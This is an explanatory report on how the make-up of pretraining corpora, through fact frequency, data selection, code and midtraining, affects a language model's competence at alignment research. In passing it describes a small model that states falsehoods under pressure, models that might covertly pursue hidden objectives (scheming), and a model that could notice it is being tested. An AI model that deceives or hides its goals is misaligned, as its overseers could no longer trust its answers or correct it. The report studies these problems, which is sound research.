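# How Pretraining Data Shapes a Model's Competence at Alignment Research

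## What a training corpus contains and what alignment research requires

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets most of its abilities from the text it is trained on. Companies and academic groups now use these models for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The field is young, and its papers, reports and forum posts make up a tiny share of a training corpus. It is an open question whether that limits how well a model does alignment research. It is also unclear how much it would help to add more such text, including text written by other models, and how this would affect the model's own behaviour.

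### How a model learns from text

Before training, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model works through them and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. After the phrase "The study found that", to take an example from Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a model might give 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students". The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, and adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that this token becomes more likely. Over a corpus of $N$ tokens, training lowers the average loss

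$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If "participants" comes next, the loss at that position is $-\log 0.08$, about 2.5; if "students" comes next, it is about 3.5. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answers.

Since the loss is an average over tokens, it splits by source: $L = \sum_s w_s L_s$, where $w_s$ is the share of tokens from source $s$ and $L_s$ is the average loss on that source. A source that supplies one token in a thousand has a weight of 0.001. This weight measures how much the source counts in the training loss, not how much the model learns from it. For example, a model already trained on a lot of statistics needs little alignment text to follow the regression table in an alignment paper.

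Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest, and its corpus covers almost every subject. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines midtraining as a stage between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised text, such as code or mathematics, with general text. Continued pretraining also uses next-token prediction, but on new documents from one field, usually to adapt a finished model. The paper treats it as the limiting case of midtraining, in which the share of general text drops to zero. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant or agent, usually by combining supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some check.

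*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code are fully public. It reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, far more than the 100 billion used in midtraining or the 50 or 100 billion then used to train the model to handle long documents. Training the base model took over 90% of the compute.

### What the corpora contain

The companies behind the strongest models disclose little about their training text, so the detailed figures come from open projects. The Allen Institute for AI built both corpora below. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) documented the earlier one in *Dolma*. The later one, Dolma 3 Mix, is the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3.

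| Kind of text | Dolma (3.06 trillion tokens) | Dolma 3 Mix (5.93 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 81.0% | 76.1% |
| Code | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Academic papers and documents | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| Reddit posts | 2.9% | no separate entry |
| Mathematical web pages | no separate entry | 2.6% |
| Public-domain books | 0.2% | no separate entry |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 0.04% |

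Common Crawl is a non-profit archive of the public web. Neither corpus has a separate entry for alignment texts, which are scattered among the web pages and academic papers.

These shares reflect the developers' choices as well as what is on the internet. The pool of text behind Dolma 3 Mix held 21.4 billion tokens of papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the final mix has 50.8 billion, so the average paper appears more than twice. Mathematical web pages appear more than four times, while the developers discarded almost half of the general web text. To choose the shares, they trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance.

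Ettinger and colleagues avoid repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, which limits this kind of upsampling. Suppose a field has produced 100 million tokens in all. Seven copies would make up about 0.01% of a six-trillion-token corpus, but 0.7% of a 100-billion-token midtraining mix. For this reason, the Olmo developers save small, valuable sources for midtraining. Their midtraining mix is roughly 28% web pages, 20% code and 19% synthetic mathematics, and the rest is mostly synthetic question-and-answer text, reasoning traces and instructions. Developers could include a small field's text in such a mix if they considered it valuable enough.

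### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

Alignment research is hard to define. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, points out that sorting work by its effects fails, because training on human feedback made language models both more obedient and more capable. He prefers to define the field by its focus on worst-case behaviour and on what goes on inside a model. For questions about training data, it is more useful to divide research by how people check it, since a result that nobody can check is hard to measure and hard to train on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) does this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he separates empirical from conceptual research. Empirical alignment research resembles normal science, in that experiments and predictions help to settle whether a piece of work is good. Evaluators of conceptual research can only think about the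 work and argue over it. Relativity was a conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but Carlsmith puts it outside his conceptual class because it made predictions that physicists could test. The division can also shift over time, as ideas about deceptive AI that people could once only argue about have become partly testable as models improved.

Reducing deception in a small model is an empirical task that a benchmark can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set it to AI agents. The target, a two-billion-parameter model, sometimes states under pressure what it otherwise gives as false, and the researcher has to devise a training method that stops this. For each benchmark $b$ the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

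$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall result is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero. A method that significantly damages general ability is disqualified.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a conceptual task, which is to judge how safe a new model is when ten papers each give evidence that it is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The case for safety is strong if the papers are independent, but much weaker if all ten rest on one unproven theory of how models behave. No benchmark measures how much weaker, and deploying the model to find out would defeat the purpose of the assessment,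 which was to make deployment safe.

Experts can still grade the arguments in such a case, even where the conclusion stays open. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects, together with critiques of them. Experts rate each critique for centrality (whether it attacks something the position depends on), strength, correctness and clarity, and then overall. One argument, from ethics, claims to derive an "ought" from an "is" using the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, presumably because the premise only reports a belief. A second critique, which finds the hidden "ought" in the claim that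 all her beliefs are true, got between 0.95 and 1. The model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and mentioned a well-known fallacy, applying the textbook objection to the wrong premise.

Models have improved since. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, on an index that gives this dataset a weight of 60%. They put the practical ceiling at about 91 because human ratings are noisy. The dataset had by then grown to 1,461 arguments, all but 16 of them rated by one researcher. A high score therefore largely means agreement with her, although the experts who rated the same arguments agreed well with one another.

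The two kinds of work also mix. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even a practical task like automated testing for bad behaviour involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

### The parts of research competence

Alignment research requires several abilities, and a change to the corpus could improve one without affecting the others. The simplest is recalling results, such as the finding that researchers have traced refusal in language models to a single direction in the models' internal activity. The alignment literature is the obvious source for such results. Another ability is knowing methods such as preference training, statistical tests and experimental controls. These appear throughout machine learning, so a model could learn them well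 from a corpus with no alignment papers.

Alignment research also requires judging which experiment will work. The agents that Chen and colleagues built rank a few candidate methods before using computing time on one, so an agent that ranks well wastes less of it. Published papers may be poor training data for this skill, since they describe the experiments researchers ran and seldom the ones they dropped. Skill at proposing ideas is even harder to assess. Bowkis and colleagues contrast predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests with designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They warn that skill at prediction may not carry over to design, and that nobody can measure the transfer without a way to grade the designs. Carlsmith's list of what empirical science demands (creativity, research taste, data interpretation, generating hypotheses, choosing between experiments)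 consists mostly of skills in judging experiments and proposing ideas.

Carrying out alignment research means writing, running and debugging code. Models learn to do this far more from the code in their corpus and from reinforcement learning on programming tasks than from the alignment literature. Writing up the results draws on scientific prose in general, but a faithful report also requires the judgement to say what a result does not show.

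Carlsmith names scarce data as one way automating alignment research could fail, because the field has few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. The worry seems strongest for judgement and ideas, and weaker for coding, where other fields supply plenty of training text.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in context

A model can produce a fact without consulting a document if training fixed that fact in its weights. It can also use a fact that a user pasted or a search tool fetched into its context window, the text it can process at one time. Knowledge in the weights has a cutoff date. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that stopped in September 2024. The arXiv portion of Olmo 3's corpus ends in April 2023 and its collection of academic PDFs ends in December 2024, so that base model can use a later paper only if it is in the context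 window.

The agents in the deception experiment rely heavily on context. Four "librarian" agents first compile a survey of earlier methods. Five researcher agents then read the survey, run a new web search before each proposal, and keep notes on what they have tried. These agents don't need to remember any particular paper, but they do need enough background to choose search terms, tell a sound method from a weak one, and turn a paragraph of description into a working program. They depend on their weights for that background, so the training corpus still matters even though a search tool makes gaps in recall easy to fill.

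### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how much alignment literature they contain, give both the same post-training, and compare them on research tasks of both kinds. One obstacle is cost, since Ettinger and colleagues put the price of training a single 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. Smaller models are cheap, but on many hard benchmarks they do no better than chance, and comparing two models that both fail at research would reveal nothing about the effect of the corpus. The agents that do succeed run on commercial models with undisclosed training data. The remaining evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from other fields.

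Some of the evidence is correlational. Earlier studies cited by Soldaini and colleagues found that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. Coverage could explain this, but a much-discussed subject may also be easier, and the models trained on the broadest data tend to be the largest. In conceptual reasoning, for example, scores on the rated arguments rise with a model's general capability, so a high score is not proof that philosophy or alignment texts in the corpus produced it.

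Controlled changes to a corpus avoid this problem. Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens, changing one decision about the data at a time so that any difference in results had a known cause. In a similar test for Olmo 3, a web mixture with much more science and software text lowered the loss on benchmark answers by 0.056 bits per byte on average, though 13 of 54 tasks got worse. The causal claim is solid but narrow, because these are small models answering questions about general knowledge, mathematics and code, and research is a longer and more varied job.

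Continuing a finished model's training on a new field takes far less compute than training a new model. But Liu and colleagues found that the timing of specialised text matters a great deal in models of 70 million to one billion parameters. They compared a model whose training data was 20% code from early on with one that received only code from about two-thirds of the way through. Over 128 billion tokens of training, the second model saw roughly twice as much code, but after fine-tuning it was worse at code and had forgotten more of its general training. So if continued pretraining on alignment papers fails to help, the same papers might still have helped earlier in training. A success is more informative, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain in a model whose developers had mixed the papers in from the start.

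Agent ablations measure how much worse a research system performs when one part is removed. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from agents working on sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user), the improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible gain. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once. These ablations changed what the agents could read but not their training corpus. Agents without the survey could still search the web, and agents without web access still had the survey, so neither condition shows how well they would have done using only the knowledge in their weights.

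## How often a subject appears in the corpus and what a model knows about it

The link between corpus share and competence is easiest to study for factual recall, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in an open corpus and then ask a model about it. The experiments so far used trivia, invented biographies and claims from other sciences, so applying their results to alignment is an extrapolation.

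### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large sets of factual questions. A document counted as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text using software that matches names to database entries. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer, another 27% contained some useful information, and about 40% were irrelevant.

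Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Questions about rare facts are unlikely to be harder in themselves, because people who could read the background text did best on them. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and chose 100 questions from each frequency band. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, but barely differed from the first on questions that had lost only a few, since the first could seldom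 answer those either. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably accounts for a small part of the drop.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that scale would solve the problem. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. They extended the line and concluded that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions, although they give $10^{15}$ in their introduction. They expected more web text to help little, because the same subjects are common or rare in all the large corpora they compared. Retrieval worked much better. When the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph, models no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones.

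### What later work changed

The relation between frequency and recall has held up in recent work. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model from the OLMo family through training and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it correctly. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of people and things more accurately than a text search can, adds that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training and how the text mentions it may also matter.

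The estimate of $10^{18}$ parameters now looks far too pessimistic. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. On average, a tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The gain was about 30 points at the middle level but only 2 at the most obscure. Li describes accuracy at each level as an S-shaped curve, which stays flat while models are too small, then climbs steeply and levels off. If that is right, extending a straight line from the early, flat part greatly overstates the size a model needs.

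Model size still matters, though. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable improvement in factual knowledge over time after accounting for size, even though small models became much better at reasoning over that period. Some of the questions ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these for researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. Li excluded machine learning and AI researchers on the grounds that training corpora cover their work unusually well. The alignment literature may share some of this advantage, since much of it is machine learning research, but Li did not measure it.

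Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer an explanation of why frequency and size both matter. A model has limited capacity, and training spends it where it reduces the loss most. Common patterns in web text come first. A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough to compete with them, and in their theory the minimum frequency is

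$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $M$ is the model's capacity and $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. In their experiments the exponent came out at about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

Below the minimum frequency, repeating a fact teaches a model almost nothing. When 320,000 invented biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. These percentages don't carry over directly to small fields, which make up far less than 30% of a real corpus. The minimum applies to each fact separately, and in these experiments a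 very small model had to divide its capacity among hundreds of thousands of people.

Gu and colleagues randomly discarded half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies while keeping the total share of biographical text the same, and the model learned four times as many facts. The remaining biographies appeared more often, which raised their facts above the minimum frequency needed for learning. Adding short summaries of the key facts to the full set increased the number learned up to twentyfold. When adding specialist text for a small field, repeating the central results may therefore work better than including every paper once. The largest models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and a varied literature would probably not show such sharp jumps.

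Storing facts may no longer be the main obstacle for the strongest models, at least for facts in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the answer after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. It knows the fact if it can also answer four questions without the passage, two of which reverse the fact ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis play its first gig?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer at once, but only 11% or 12% when they could reason first.

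Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. These figures do not apply to the alignment literature, because developers favour Wikipedia when they assemble a corpus, and even an obscure Wikipedia page probably gets more weight than an obscure forum post.

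### Why one wording may not be enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already shown under controlled conditions that a model can store facts and still fail to recall them when questioned. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on questions about the other half.

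With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions. Most of that came from birth dates, which always stood directly after the name. A model more than five times larger, which saw each biography 1,350 times, did no better. What helped was variety in the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
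| Five wordings, with the sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had seen a single version of each biography, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences (birth date, birth city and university) and not to the person, so it could not answer a question that contained only the person's name. Training on five shuffled versions tied the facts to the name, and the classifiers could then read all six almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

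Two further results are relevant to small fields. When only some of the people had varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about the others. So a model trained on many accounts of machine learning may learn more from a single alignment paper, although nobody has tested this. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training also raised accuracy, to 86.6% even with one biography per person, compared with 9.7% when the questions came later.

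Wording seems to matter less in the newest models. Calderon and colleagues asked each question in two phrasings, one close to Wikipedia and one more natural, and found no significant difference, probably because the web already describes most Wikipedia facts in many ways. A technical result that appears only in one paper and one forum post lacks that variety, so it is closer to the single biography. Developers can have a model write the missing versions, as in the synthetic expansion of small corpora. The rarest facts are monofacts, which occur exactly once in the training data.

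### Scientific claims

Research questions seldom have one-word answers like those of trivia questions. *ScienceMeter* (2025) tests whole claims from scientific papers in ten fields, from computer science to education. Each of its 5,148 topics has a paper from before the model's training cutoff, a newer paper that cites it, and a still newer one that stands in for future research. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim that the paper supports and one that it does not. The model being tested judges such claims and also states a paper's main claim itself. If the model is not confident in its answer, the claim counts as unknown rather than correct or incorrect.

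The researchers then update the model with the abstracts of the new papers and measure three things. Preservation is the share of older claims the model got right before the update that it still gets right. Acquisition is the share of previously unknown claims from the new papers that the model now gets right. Projection is the same share for claims from the future papers, which the model has never seen. Projection comes closest to what a researcher does, but judging a finished claim is still much easier than thinking of an experiment.

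In computer science, the best scores were 85.9% for preservation, 71.7% for acquisition and 37.7% for projection, averaged over two models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. No single method of updating did well on all three. The methods included continued pretraining on the abstracts and placing the relevant abstract in the prompt. The larger model was better at stating a new paper's main claim with the abstract in the prompt (79.3% acquisition) than after continued pretraining (68.3%). But when it had to state the main claim of an older paper with the newer abstract in the prompt, it kept only 42.9% of the answers it had previously got right, and most of the rest became confident errors. A search tool can therefore interfere with what a model has already learned, at least in a model of this size.

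*ScienceMeter* also tests whether models learn new claims more easily in fields that their corpus covers well. It estimates coverage by counting how often the 100 rarest tokens in 1,000 abstracts from each field occur in Dolma. The average ranged from 20.9 million occurrences per token for agricultural and food sciences to 42.2 million for business, with computer science at 33.0 million. Coverage correlated relatively weakly with acquisition. The pace of a field seemed to matter more, since preservation and projection were lower in fields whose recent papers attract many citations (correlations of −0.71 and −0.74).

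This comparison is poor evidence that coverage doesn't matter. The rare tokens are mostly ordinary words or word fragments. The computer science list includes "Thanks" and "camera", and the medicine list includes "chicken". The model was Llama 3.1, which was not trained on Dolma. The counts also differ by no more than a factor of two. BLOOM's accuracy on trivia rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the coverage would add only about 3 points, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of only ten fields.

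A comparison of individual names gave the opposite result. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training several models on updated facts and found that a name's frequency in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned anything new about it. The models learned new facts about common names but later lost them, and they learned little or nothing about rare names. If the same holds for technical concepts, continued pretraining on new alignment papers would work best for subjects the original corpus already covered.

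### From recall to research skill

The evidence that frequency improves recall is strong, because the correlations agree with the retraining experiment and the controlled work on biographies. There is no comparable evidence for research skill. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether their findings extend beyond factual questions. The nearest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematical corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. As with biographies, small models learned the calculation only when the corpus made up a large enough share of the training text. This shows that learning a procedure can also depend on frequency, but the procedure was a single line of arithmetic, which is much simpler than research.

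Li's results suggest that facts and skills develop differently in models. Models of a given size have become better at reasoning but not at recalling obscure facts. A model could therefore become much better at experiments without learning more about the alignment literature, and one that had memorized the literature could still choose experiments badly.

A model's average loss on alignment papers would not settle the matter either. In one run of the continued pretraining study, the loss kept falling and then levelled off, while recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that something else matters more for later training and for repeated attempts, namely how much probability the pretrained model gives to good answers. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response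 $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability, they define

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

for responses drawn from the data. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so despite the name, a low value is good. The average loss depends on the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, and a mean can hide a few very bad cases. It also adds up small errors over a long response, even if the response remains within reach. In a toy task about finding paths in graphs, the average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better predictor of whether one of $N$ attempts would succeed.

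Suppose each attempt has probability $p$ of being a good answer, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one good answer in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $N = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%. With $p = 0.0001$ it is 1.0%, and the model would need about 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Yet the loss per token barely changes. Making a particular answer 100 times less likely adds $\log 100$, about 4.6, to the total loss on that answer, which is less than 0.01 per token if the answer is 500 tokens long. Reinforcement learning has the same problem as repeated sampling, since it can only reward good answers that the model produces.

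The theory does not show that more alignment text would raise $p$. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the training data already gives good answers a reasonable probability, which is uncertain for a small and young field. One of their examples shows why this assumption matters. One text in 1,000 uses a certain method, and by chance the training sample contains none of these texts. A model that fits the sample exactly gives the method a probability of zero. Its coverage is still excellent, because it misses only 0.1% of responses, but if a research problem requires that method, the model will never produce it, however many attempts it makes.

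The formula also counts good answers without accounting for who would recognise them. In the experiment on reducing deception in a small model, a benchmark can pick the best of 100 methods. When the task is to judge whether ten safety papers all rest on the same unproven theory, an expert would have to read all 100 answers and could still choose the wrong one.

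## Adding a subject to the corpus and taking it out

Researchers have added subjects to a corpus or removed them while keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. These experiments covered web pages, code, mathematics, medicine and sensitive biology, and most measured loss or short answers. Nobody seems to have varied the amount of alignment literature in a corpus.

### Choosing web pages that resemble a test

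Developers can strengthen a subject without writing any new text, because the web holds more pages than most of them train on and they can choose different ones. At Apple, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested how far this goes in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), favours pages that resemble benchmark questions:

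1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It processes the benchmarks' training questions and a sample of 10 million web pages, less than 0.1% of the pool.
2. For each question, the software ranks the sampled pages by similarity. A page's score depends on its best rank for any question, so a page that closely matches one question beats a page that loosely matches many.
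3. A small, fast classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of the sampled pages and then scores the rest of the pool. The developer trains on the highest-scoring pages, which by default supply 10% of the pool's tokens.

The researchers trained more than 500 models, using between $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations each, and compared how much compute different data selections needed to reach the same average score on ten standard benchmarks. The benchmarks cover science questions, trivia, common sense and language understanding. BETR needed 2.1 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection method, and 4.7 times less than no selection. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, it needed 1.8 times less on one collection of web pages and 2.5 times less on another. With each collection, scores improved on nine of the ten benchmarks. Removing pages that overlapped with the test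 questions changed the average by only 0.2 points, so leaked answers do not explain the gains.

Compared with no selection, BETR cut the compute needed by a factor of 10.4 on easy science questions but only 1.8 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents rather than spread throughout ordinary text. Results in alignment research are concentrated this way, but the judgement needed to choose an experiment probably is not.

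Targeting some benchmarks can also lower a model's scores on others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pages matched to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, scored 53.0% on it. A model trained on pages matched to a common-sense benchmark scored 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Matching pages to all ten benchmarks avoided most of these losses on those ten, but the resulting model scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) later reported that BETR models did 10 to 19 percentage points worse than models trained on randomly chosen text at predicting the last word of a passage, a task the selection had not targeted. On three other untargeted tasks, the two kinds of model were within 2.3 points of each other.

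Mizrahi and colleagues also matched web pages to whole kinds of text and measured the average on the same ten benchmarks:

| Text that the chosen pages resemble | Average score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 56.0 |
| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv papers | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 56.3 |
| Mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

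Training only on the web pages most like research papers made a model worse at general tasks than training on unselected pages. This is a reason not to build a corpus mostly from research prose, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding papers to a broad corpus, as the Olmo developers did. The benchmarks used to compare the models also do not test research ability.

The best share of the pool to keep rises with the amount of computing. Mizrahi and colleagues fitted

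$$F_{\text{opt}} = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

where $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the percentage of tokens to keep and $C$ is the number of operations in training. Small models did best on about the top 3% of the text, and the researchers predict that models trained with $10^{23}$ operations would do best on about 30%. At $10^{24}$ operations, roughly what the largest Olmo 3 model took, the formula gives 40%, though this goes beyond the range they tested. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. So the developer of a large model has less reason to narrow the corpus, and can include a small field without giving up much else. Mizrahi and colleagues did not check whether the gains from selection survive post-training.

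### Adding code

BETR changes the amount of many subjects at once. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2025) varies only the amount of code. Its tests leave out programming tasks in order to measure how code affects other abilities.

They used two designs. In the competitive design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced between 0% and 90% of the ordinary text. In the additive design, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of ordinary text, with code on top. If $m$ is the share of code, the total is

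$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{lang}}}{1-m}$$

so a corpus that is half code has 264 billion tokens. A loss in the competitive design could come from the missing ordinary text, and a gain in the additive design could come from the longer training. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained models on ordinary text alone, with the same totals as the additive mixtures. All the models had about 374 million parameters, and each mixture had five training runs with different random seeds.

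Code helped most with tasks that require structured output. One such task is translating "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a logical formula when the model has seen the words and the grammar but not in that combination. On the harder examples, the fitted line rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the competitive design, and by 16.5 in the additive design. Code had almost no effect on whether the formulas were well formed, so the models did not simply get better at balancing brackets. Arithmetic also improved, although in the competitive design it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline.

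Other abilities got worse in both designs, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, understanding what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code significantly raised the upper quartile of the effects and increased their spread, but did not significantly change the mean ($p = 0.10$).

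This is good causal evidence that training on a subject can improve skills outside that subject, at least in small models. The coding and formal reasoning a model uses in alignment research may therefore come partly from text that never mentions alignment. The trade-off between subjects matters less for alignment research, because a field that makes up 0.01% of a corpus displaces almost no other text.

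### How close the added text is to the task

A developer who wants to prepare a model for a particular task has to decide which text will help. Liu and colleagues compared five midtraining mixtures (code, mathematics, instructions, general knowledge and high-quality web pages) and then fine-tuned the models on four kinds of task. They measured how close each mixture $M$ was to a task $T$, compared with C4, the web corpus they used for pretraining:

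$$\text{PA}(M \rightarrow T) = \text{prox}(M,T) - \text{prox}(\text{C4},T)$$

They call this the proximity advantage. A positive value means that the mixture resembles the task more than ordinary web text does. The proximity between two collections of text depends only on how often each token occurs in them:

$$\text{prox} = 0.4\,S_{\text{cos}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{Jac}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{JS}}$$

Here $S_{\text{cos}}$ is the cosine similarity of the token frequencies, $S_{\text{Jac}}$ is the share of the combined vocabulary that both collections use, and $S_{\text{JS}}$ measures how similar the two frequency distributions are. The researchers first tried embeddings, but these gave implausible similarities between code and ordinary language.

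In the one-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20% code lowered the loss on Python programs after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. None of the other mixtures changed it by more than 0.001. The mathematics mixture lowered the loss on word problems from 0.942 to 0.851, and code lowered it slightly, to 0.927. No mixture noticeably lowered the loss on science questions, and code and mathematics raised it a little. Midtraining therefore helped when the task differed greatly from web text and the mixture resembled the task. In the smallest models, with 70 million parameters, proximity advantage correlated with the improvement at 0.87. The correlation was weaker in larger models, and much of it probably comes from the few cases where a code or mathematics mixture matched the task.

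By this measure, alignment papers would look like poor candidates for midtraining. A forum post about deceptive AI uses mostly ordinary English, and a paper on preference training shares most of its vocabulary with other machine learning papers. The measure also covers the whole mixture, including the general text, so a mixture with 0.7% alignment literature would look almost the same as one with none. The small effect on loss that this implies may be correct. But token counts cannot show whether a text would teach good judgement, because a sound argument and a flawed one can use the same words in the same proportions.

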